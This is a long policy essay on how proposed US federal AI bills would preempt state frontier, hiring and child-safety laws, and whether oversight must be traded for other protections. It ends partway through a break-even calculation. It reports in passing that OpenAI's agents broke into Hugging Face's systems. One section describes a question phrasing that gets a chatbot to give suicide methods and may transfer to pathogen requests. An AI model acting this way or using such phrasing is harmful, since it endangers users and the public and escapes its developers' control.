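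Bullock was less certain about chatbot laws for children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws apply to the company that operates the chatbot, but the company may have to change how the model is trained to comply. DLA Piper, by contrast, listed laws on companion chatbots among those the draft would leave alone. Who is right probably depends on the duty. A company can meet California's requirement to remind minors every three hours to take a break by changing its app, so that duty looked likely to survive on either reading. Duties about what a chatbot may say to a child were more likely to be preempted.

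Illinois's hiring rule would probably have survived, because an employer can comply by changing how it uses a product or choosing another. An employer that had trained its own screening model would have had a somewhat better argument against the rule.

The sponsors described their clause much more narrowly. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on marking AI-generated content, and would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that list was complete, the draft would not have removed any state protections for job applicants or children.

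But judges apply the words that Congress enacts, and a document from one sponsor's office would carry little weight against them. Bullock responded that the sponsors should put their account into the text of the bill. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same things, and leaves other state laws in place. He predicted that such an amendment would win over most AI safety groups and at least stop some child safety advocates from opposing the bill.

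Under either reading, the June draft would have barred Illinois from enforcing the training rule for three years, because the rule explicitly regulates training. The state could have rewritten it as a ban on offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That version would have survived a facial reading, but under a functional reading the outcome would have depended on whether a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's output. A company would have argued that filters miss problems that develop over a long conversation and that only training works. This argument is stronger the more effective training is compared with filtering, so the state would have been most likely to lose where its rule was most needed.

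Bullock was most concerned about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects worsening risks to make it possible to pass laws that no legislature would have passed in 2026. These laws count as losses only if his forecast is right, but state legislators took it seriously. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year freeze and warning that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House had opposed, also signed. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a conference in December, according to Keith.

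Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, went further. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, she said the draft would trade away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That is too strong, because ordinary civil rights and consumer laws would have survived and the federal audits had some value. Her complaint is fairer if she meant that the people who lost protections would have received little in return. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that enacting it as written would do more harm than good.

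### The FRONTIER Act's duties

H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23, dropped most of the June draft's other subjects and arranged its duties in three tiers. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
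| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed organization that continually assesses whether the safeguards are adequate |

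Some of the bill's requirements go beyond those of any state. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas the three state laws require a report only after death or injury. States would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could ask to receive reports and could sue developers to enforce the federal duties.

The power to issue emergency orders is also new. A company that violated one could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also bar federal officials, including the president, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through these orders. Bullock describes why Congress might want such a limit. In June the administration used export controls to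 stop the AI developer Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Under the act, the government would have to put its reasons in writing, and the company could challenge them in court.

The standard for adequate safety is less demanding than it first appears, because safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the companies would make this judgment themselves before releasing a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it. The outside assessors would provide some check, but only on the very large developers.

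### What section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. This is close to the like-for-like preemption Bullock had asked for.

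Most protections against bias would survive. Illinois's hiring rule falls outside all three areas, and the savings clause preserves civil rights laws that govern how businesses use AI. A state could probably also require companies that make hiring software to test it for bias. Section 9 doesn't prohibit such a duty, so it should survive even though the savings clause doesn't clearly protect it. That clause preserves rules for deployers only if they put no duties on developers, and a company could argue that this condition shows Congress wanted developers free of all state duties. The argument seems weak, because Congress would then have had no reason to list three areas.

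The savings clause for children is the broadest. It covers laws on protecting minors from harms caused by AI, and it mentions age verification, parental controls and content promoting self-harm. The training rule would survive because it is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports, and because it protects minors from content the clause names. It wouldn't matter that the rule regulates training, since the proviso about developers does not apply to this part of the clause. Utah's HB 286, if Fiefia brings it back, would probably lose its public safety plan and keep its child protection plan.

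The bill's wording on incident reporting is too broad. The bill limits the other two areas to catastrophic risk, but the third begins with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives "material failure of a safety mitigation" as an example. Section 9 defines a "developer" as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, apart from businesses that only deploy one. Suppose Illinois required the makers of voice-cloning software to tell the attorney general whenever criminals got around their safeguards and used the software to defraud people. A company could argue that section 9 forbids the requirement. If it won, the state would lose a protection against fraud and get nothing in its place, because a small voice-cloning firm is not a frontier developer and would have no federal duty to report. Illinois could reply that this part of the bill is headed "Frontier AI Incident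 Reporting", and a judge might well agree, but limiting the text to catastrophic incidents at frontier developers would remove the doubt.

In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson warned that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws on AI's dangers to patients and consumers. He did not say which wording he meant, but the incident clause is the most likely source. If Illinois extended its training rule to adults and required developers to report every failure, the clause might also preempt the reporting requirement for adults, though the duty to train would probably survive.

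ARI also objected that the preemption would start at once, while the private market in safety assessments would take years to set up. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, Commerce would have until the end of December 2027 to write the rules for safety frameworks and set up licensing for assessors. Companies would have until July 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. If section 9 displaced the state laws on the day of signing, California could not enforce its framework duty in the year before that deadline, and the Illinois audits due from January 2028 would never begin. For some months the country would have less frontier oversight than before the bill became law.

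Whether this gap would exist depends partly on the meaning of "new". If it refers to obligations that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 would stay in force and states would lose only the power to add to it. If it refers to obligations beyond those in the federal law, the bill would preempt existing state laws too. The second reading looks more likely, because the bill says that states may not "adopt or enforce" such obligations and its sponsors have named three existing laws as targets. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until each federal duty takes effect.

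Carson's third objection was that the July bill's preemption would never expire. The June draft, by contrast, would have returned the whole subject to the states after three years. The July bill also lets Commerce raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If Commerce raised them, some developers would fall outside the federal system, but section 9 would still shield them from state rules on the same subjects. The bill would come closer to like-for-like preemption if it let states regulate any developer without a federal duty.

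The bill would also displace state law outside section 9, by making licensed assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, so an assessor who was merely careless would owe victims nothing. This immunity would reduce the fear of being sued, which is one of the few things that makes an assessor cautious about approving a client's work. Congress may think that nobody would enter the business without it, and victims could still sue the developer.

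### Trahan's floor

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if the federal deadline were longer. The July bill already left the training rule in place, and the revision would too. As of November 29 Trahan had not released the full text. The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the legislative process would have to start again in the next one.

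Much would depend on who decides whether a state law is "more protective". If the bill left the decision to the courts, companies and states would have to litigate one provision at a time, and nobody would know in the meantime which rules apply. The Commerce Department could decide faster, but it belongs to an administration that tried to stop Utah from passing a frontier law. States could decide for themselves, much as agencies in New York and Illinois can now decide whether a federal rule is equivalent to their own, but companies would doubt that any state would ever rule against its own law.

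The comparison can be hard because the Illinois law is more protective than the July bill for some companies and less protective for others. A company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $900 million on AI development over three years would have to hire an auditor under the Illinois law but not under the July bill. For a company the size of OpenAI, however, the federal assessment would go deeper than the Illinois audit. If judges compared whole laws, Illinois might lose its audits of smaller companies because its audits of the largest are weaker. If they compared each duty separately, Illinois would keep those audits, but companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

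Some state duties can't be ranked as stricter or weaker than federal ones. For example, a state might require developers to publish more detail about how they test for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could then judge the tests better, but criminals might learn how to get around them. People could reasonably disagree about whether that law protects the public more than a federal law that permits redactions. The revised bill would work better if it listed which state duties count as stricter, such as shorter reporting deadlines or more frequent audits, and left only the rest to the courts.

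### The case for one national rule

The sponsors argue that a patchwork of state laws is a poor fit for this technology. In an article that DLA Piper quotes, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". A developer will not usually train a separate model for each state, so if Illinois dictates how a model must be trained, people in Texas will use the result without having had a vote on it. This is a good reason for Congress to set rules on training, and it applies as much to the training rule as to rules on pathogens.

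Industry puts more weight on cost and confusion. At the same December conference, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said companies need a "harmonized national approach". He mentioned states that require websites to verify ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He also said that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from some states because they can't afford to comply.

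Those are real costs, but the FRONTIER Act would do little to reduce them. Its savings clause leaves age verification to the states, and small businesses do not train models with more than 10^26 operations. The act would relieve only a handful of very large developers, which currently face three frontier laws with nearly the same definitions and duties. Where these laws differ, a developer can usually comply with all three by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

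The case for uniformity becomes stronger if more states act. Twenty states might each require their own audits, with different standards and auditors, and every auditor would ask for access to unreleased models. Each additional auditor would cost money and create another opportunity for a leak. This is a reasonable argument for overriding state audit rules once a good federal audit exists, and a weaker one before then. It does not support removing a state's protections for children or job applicants.

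Bullock also argues that the federal government can regulate better than the states. It has more staff, expertise and experience with complicated rules, and it is the natural place to handle threats to national security. These are reasons to create federal duties, but they don't show that states should stop enforcing their own. Federal auditors would be no less competent if Illinois had auditors too.

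Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC proposed a way to get much of the benefit of uniformity without a broad ban on state law. Congress would find the strongest state protections and match them in a federal law. Courts would displace a state rule only where it directly conflicted with the federal one. If the federal law was strong enough, states would have little reason to add to it. Schruers would probably want more certainty, because a state could still add requirements whenever its legislature thought the federal law had fallen behind.

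### How far each version is a trade

The table shows what would probably happen to several kinds of state law, under the readings that seem most likely. The training rule and the voice-cloning rule are hypothetical.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois hiring rule | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's SB 189, where it binds developers | Blocked for three years | Survives | Survives |
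| Ordinary fraud law | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Duty to report fraud by voice cloning | Survives, as a rule on released products | In doubt | Probably survives |
| Training rule for chatbots used by minors | Blocked for three years | Survives | Survives |
| State frontier laws | Blocked for three years | Main duties blocked permanently | Stricter duties survive |

The June draft would have suspended some state protections against bias and harm to children, and many future ones, in exchange for federal audits of frontier developers. The worst of this loss was unnecessary for the sponsors' stated purpose of replacing only a few laws, most of them on frontier models.

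The July bill mostly replaces state frontier law with federal frontier law. The legislator from Illinois could vote for it without giving up the hiring rule or her state's protections for children. She would give up Illinois's audits and the state's right to strengthen them later, in return for nationwide audits and emergency powers. The incident clause could still remove some protections against present harms, but the sponsors could fix that without weakening any federal duty.

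Under the November outline, Illinois would give up very little of either kind of law. But developers would have to accept federal audits and emergency orders while still facing stricter state laws, so they would get little of the uniformity they wanted in return.

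## Whether oversight has to be bought with other protections

If the legislator from Illinois could get federal audits and keep her state's hiring rule, she would have no reason to give up the rule. Supporters of a concession therefore have to show that she can't have both. Their argument requires that frontier oversight and present-harm protections compete for the same attention, money and political effort, and that frontier oversight won't pass unless its supporters give something up.

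Competition for time and money, if it is real, mostly threatens protections that legislatures haven't passed yet and laws that agencies have too little money to enforce. A shortage of time for AI gives Congress a reason not to start work on a new federal law about biased hiring, but no reason to void the Illinois rule, because leaving a state law alone takes none of Congress's time or money. Trying to override state laws has taken a lot of both since May 2025.

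### Whether the two goals compete

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, published a well-known version of the competition argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. They wrote that AI already causes harm, and that talk of it ending humanity distracts from that harm. They also thought such talk suits technology companies, which face fewer awkward questions about hypothetical future systems than about the products they sell now.

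*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this kind of argument into two steps. First, talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, has to cause something else, such as more hype and investment. Second, that effect has to distract people from present harms. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract people from present harms. But then the distraction comes from lobbying, which companies would presumably do whether or not anyone worried about extinction.

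Some researchers think the line between the two camps is badly drawn. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up how advanced a system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. Someone who studies biased lending software today may worry about its effect on inequality over fifty years. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the camps could support the same policies for different reasons, as people often do in law and politics. Henrik Sætra and John Danaher warned in 2023 that the quarrel could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged. They wanted people to separate the size of a risk from the politics around it. On that view, Hanna and Bender may be right about what companies gain from talk of extinction, but nobody could infer from that how likely extinction is.

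A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds by asking why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks. Whether they can is partly an empirical question. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

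The three experiments ran between February and June 2024, two with Americans only and one with equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Each group except the control read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

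Headlines about existential threats from AI raised people's ratings of its capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

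One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such drop. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about bias or job losses.

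These survey results are much weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a committee with one free hearing date has to choose a subject. The published test relies on ratings taken soon after people had read the headlines, so it can't show how a ministry divides its budget or which bill a party leader brings to a vote. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about funding, expertise and regulatory attention, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

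Britain's AI Safety Institute did drop a present harm. When the government set it up in November 2023, it was to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

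The timing suggests that British ministers may have dropped bias from the institute's work because it had become politically awkward, and not because it competed with other work for the institute's staff. A few days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the new US administration was openly hostile to rules on bias. The government still included fraud and child sexual abuse, both present harms, among the institute's concerns, and it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

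### Incident reporting for both purposes

Fraud and harm to children may have stayed on the British list because the same work can often address both them and catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is an example. Suppose some teenagers find a way of phrasing questions that gets a chatbot to describe suicide methods. The phrasing may also work for questions about pathogens, because developers train models to refuse all kinds of dangerous requests in much the same way. If the developer had to report the suicide answers, the office that received the report could ask about pathogens before anyone had tried the phrasing on them.

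The three state frontier laws wouldn't require a report about the teenagers unless the failure also met their definitions of a critical incident. A legislature could add a category for serious harm to minors and send the reports to the same office. Utah's HB 286 would have done part of this. Alongside its public safety and child protection plans, the bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to one state office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast.

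Criminals use AI for fraud every day. If developers reported every case to a shared office, its staff might overlook a rare report about a model that had escaped its developer's control. Keeping fraud reports in a separate queue and requiring them only for frauds above a minimum size would probably prevent this.

Bias is harder to fit into such a system. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software was unfair to her, and a single rejection proves very little. Someone has to compare the results for hundreds of applicants, which takes statisticians and employers' records. An auditor who knows how to test whether a model helps with pathogens may not be able to do this. Bias is therefore the most likely of the three present harms to be neglected when a government has one office and a small budget.

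Some legislators still want one law to cover both oversight of frontier models and protections against present harms. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an outline that combines audits and incident reporting for frontier models with youth safety and fairness in important decisions about people. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the outline for not mentioning preemption and said its demand for fair decisions would probably lead to violations of free speech. The outline suggests that an influential senator doesn't think she has to choose between oversight and other protections.

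Neglecting present harms may also make catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems can worsen other existential risks. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it supports working on both present harms and catastrophic risks, but not any particular split of funding.

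### What states passed without a concession

California, New York and Illinois all enacted laws on frontier models without weakening protections against present AI harms, so oversight can pass without such a concession.

Supporters of the state laws made their concessions on frontier oversight itself, such as the audits first planned in California and New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state bills, found that the strictest bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. The state record shows that modest oversight can pass without giving up other protections. It is less encouraging for stronger measures, apart from Illinois's audits.

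So the legislator could accept weaker federal oversight and keep the hiring rule, an option the necessity argument leaves out. Whether a concession is "necessary" depends on how much oversight she is trying to get, so anyone who calls it necessary should specify which duties would be lost without it.

Companies also don't bargain as a single group. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported the State Senate's frontier bill, while OpenAI objected to it and pointed to Illinois as a model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If a company opposes one frontier bill but recommends another state's approach, legislators can get its cooperation by changing the frontier duties, and don't necessarily have to offer it relief from other laws.

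Utah is the clearest case of failure. The White House called HB 286 "unfixable" in its letter, and the bill died in the Senate despite passing easily through committee. This shows that federal opposition can stop even a popular Republican bill, but not that a concession would have saved it, because calling a bill unfixable isn't a request for changes. The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, went on to beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5 in a June primary. Many factors affect primaries, but his quarrel with the White House evidently didn't ruin him with Republican voters.

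### Why Congress might still demand one

Passing a law is harder in Congress than in a state legislature. In 2026 a bill on frontier models needed Republican leaders' support to reach the floor of either chamber, 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and the signature of a president who disliked regulating AI. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) points to Congress's record of getting stuck on technology policy, including privacy and social media. If Congress can rarely pass anything on technology, people who want oversight may have to accept whatever deal attracts enough votes.

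History supports part of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, found that federal regulation is most likely when its supporters can compromise with an industry coalition, and that companies often want a single national rule as part of the bargain. But it also found that Congress doesn't usually preempt state law without a federal replacement, and that writing the federal rule helps legislators see which state powers to remove. This is a reason to expect federal audits to come with preemption of state audits, but not a reason to expect preemption of a hiring rule.

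A concession can also lose votes. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that after the Great American AI Act appeared in June, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Even a temporary preemption lost the sponsors support. Anyone who claims that preemption is needed to pass a bill has to count the votes it loses as well as the votes it gains.

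The Senate talks in September are the best available evidence of what held up a bipartisan bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to people involved, a proposal from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was the only one with a chance before 2027. Within a week, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the time to act before the midterm elections had almost run out. The senators had been close to agreement, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report from the news outlet Punchbowl. They put the bill on hold after disagreements with Anthropic, which wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions.

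That account is secondhand and probably incomplete. But if it is right, the dispute was about how strong federal oversight should be, and offering to void state laws on bias or child safety wouldn't have resolved it.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The company confirmed on October 16 that the draft was its own, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is a useful test of the second premise because it shows what one large developer wanted in exchange for accepting federal oversight.

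The draft would require large developers to test their most capable models, publish the results and have independent evaluators assess the risks. An evaluator would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a license. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

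Commerce could not block a model on its own authority, though it could under the FRONTIER Act. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale the state frontier laws call catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

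The draft's preemption would cover the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that child safety and civil rights laws would stay in force. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

That last provision drew the strongest criticism. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for any court to restrict a dangerous model, because it would take the power away from states and set a very high bar for the federal government. He also objected that the draft would have judges weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. A list of considerations that all favor the company would help its lawyers, even though a judge would be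 unlikely to overlook the danger that led Commerce to go to court.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* mentions a lawsuit in which eight states want a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin has read the provision on state court powers correctly, a state could no longer get such an order on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would preserve liability under state common law, so victims could still sue for damages, but only after the harm had occurred.

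Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the exchange was a bad one. The draft offered some transparency and little enforcement, and in return would override the state laws he considered most important. Mowshowitz wrote his first response before he had read the full text, relying on others who had. He doubted that the bill would make people safer than no bill would, and saw no need to compromise when support for regulation was growing.

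In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Congress should preempt state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, held the company to that condition, saying the October draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state law, for instance on how quickly companies must report incidents.

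The framework partly supports him. It recommended standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system, and the draft contained no licensing. But the framework had also listed a requirement to go to court as one acceptable limit on an agency's power, so the judge's role was not a retreat. The framework proposed 15 days for incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so a federal law could have met Anthropic's June condition for preemption and still weakened the rules in those two states.

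Charlie Bullock partly defended the draft, calling it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and noting that other leading developers had proposed nothing comparable. It improved on the FRONTIER Act by giving auditors ongoing work and better access to information. Bullock agreed that it gave weaker powers to write detailed rules and order emergency shutdowns. But he thought someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. He did not defend the lack of licensing this way, and it raised the same worry he had about Illinois's audits.

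Anthropic had reason for that distrust, since the administration had barred it from Pentagon work in February and in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Cato Institute also favors a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge, because it fears that officials would otherwise punish companies whose models produce speech they dislike. The case for court review is good, but it would hold just as well if states kept their own powers, since state judges can review evidence too.

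Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, said the draft was meant to put the June framework into legislative language for a few offices and didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The company would rewrite the clause, he said, to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He compared the court procedure to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier models may be impossible to undo.

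Cimino also pointed out that the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage came from California law. Mowshowitz answered that events had since shown them to be too high. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without meeting either threshold.

One of Cimino's remarks bears on the second premise. He said some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about any bill that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or federal level. He has talked to those members, so his remark is evidence that some votes depend on preemption. But he works for a company that would benefit from preemption, and he didn't say how many members he meant.

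Even by his account, nobody needed to give up the Illinois hiring rule. The draft would mostly exchange state frontier law and state court powers for federal frontier law. It would do little about ordinary fraud. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Commerce couldn't block a model on the grounds that criminals were using it to defraud people. But the draft wouldn't take away fraud victims' existing protections.

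A legislator who offered to void the hiring rule would therefore offer more than this company had asked for. The Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act didn't ask for it in July either. Neither bill has become law, so other companies and other Republicans may want more, but they should have to say so before anyone offers it.

### The November election and the cost of waiting

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities from January at 259 or more of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, and in the Senate they will need only four Republicans to overcome a filibuster.

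President Trump can still veto the result, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat voted yes, an override would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats may get some help from Republicans skeptical of the AI industry, but that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

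The election therefore weakened the case for making a concession to get an oversight bill through Congress, but the case for making one to get Trump's signature is largely intact. A Republican committee chair can no longer keep a bill from a vote by insisting on preemption. Trump can still veto it, and he has wanted preemption since 2025. But before giving up the hiring rule, the legislator from Illinois would need some evidence that he would sign a frontier bill that included preemption, because she would gain nothing if he vetoed federal audits anyway. His administration opposed HB 286 outright, and in September he preferred a voluntary accord with six technology executives.

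Democrats have already started asking for more. Trahan may pursue her revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. The revision would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. A cross-party group of more than two dozen House members has also formed a caucus on AI safety. Voters seem to care about the subject. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

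Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If several of those states now pass frontier laws, developers will have more reason to want a national rule. They may then accept stronger federal duties in exchange for like-for-like preemption, so supporters of oversight could bargain without giving up hiring or child safety laws. Companies that want preemption can still seek a deal with the outgoing Congress before the new one meets in January, but supporters of oversight who expect better terms next year have little reason to hurry.

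Waiting longer could mean years without a federal law. Suppose the legislator thinks that a bill without a concession has a 25 percent chance of becoming law in 2027, and the same chance in 2028 if it fails the first time. The chance that it fails in both years is about 56 percent (0.75²). If a new president raises the chance of passage to 60 percent in 2029, the chance of still having no law at the end of that year falls to about 22 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but anyone who recommends waiting should have their own estimates.

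During those years the three state frontier laws would still provide some oversight. A federal law would add emergency orders, deeper assessments of the largest developers, and officials with the expertise to write detailed rules. Waiting would mean going without these additions, which could matter enormously if a dangerous model appeared in 2027. The loss would still be smaller than if the choice were between federal oversight and none, as people sometimes present it.

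State protections may also change in the meantime. Jung describes how the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's original AI Act in April 2026. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The department might try the same against Illinois's hiring rule. But it would have to challenge each state law separately and show that it is unlawful, whereas a federal preemption clause could void dozens at once. Giving up the hiring rule in a deal because a lawsuit might overturn it would make its loss certain.

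Fast progress in AI makes delay more dangerous, as supporters of a quick deal often argue, but it also makes a bad deal more dangerous. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws preempted, only Congress could strengthen the rules, and Congress is slow. Someone who expects much more capable models within two years should want a law soon, but should also insist that it let the agency update the rules and that any preemption expire unless Congress renews it.

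## The argument from the size of the danger

Suppose the legislator from Illinois decides that she can't get federal audits without giving up the hiring rule. A supporter of the bill may urge her to vote for it because a catastrophe would be much worse than biased hiring. The Fortune opinion article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) makes a similar appeal. It warns that every lost day threatens "humanity itself" and argues that Congress shouldn't let a dispute over preemption derail a law the country needs.

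The argument goes like this:

1. A catastrophe involving a frontier model would be vastly worse than the present harms that the package leaves unprevented.
2. The package would make such a catastrophe less likely.
3. The loss of protection against present harms is bounded.
4. So Congress should pass the package.

The argument has considerable merit. An applicant whom biased software rejects may suffer badly, but she can apply elsewhere and can still sue under ordinary discrimination law. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed millions of people, no later law could bring them back. Congress could restore the hiring rule if the bargain turned out badly, and the audits would protect job applicants along with everyone else. A supporter only has to think that slightly reducing the chance of an enormous loss is worth more than the hiring rule, even if the rule has value and a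 catastrophe is unlikely.

### The break-even calculation

The required cut in the yearly probability of a catastrophe depends on L, the harm that the weakened laws would have prevented each year, and H, the harm of one catastrophe. If the package lowers that probability by d, it lowers the expected harm from catastrophes by d × H a year. The package breaks even when d × H equals L, so d must be at least L/H.

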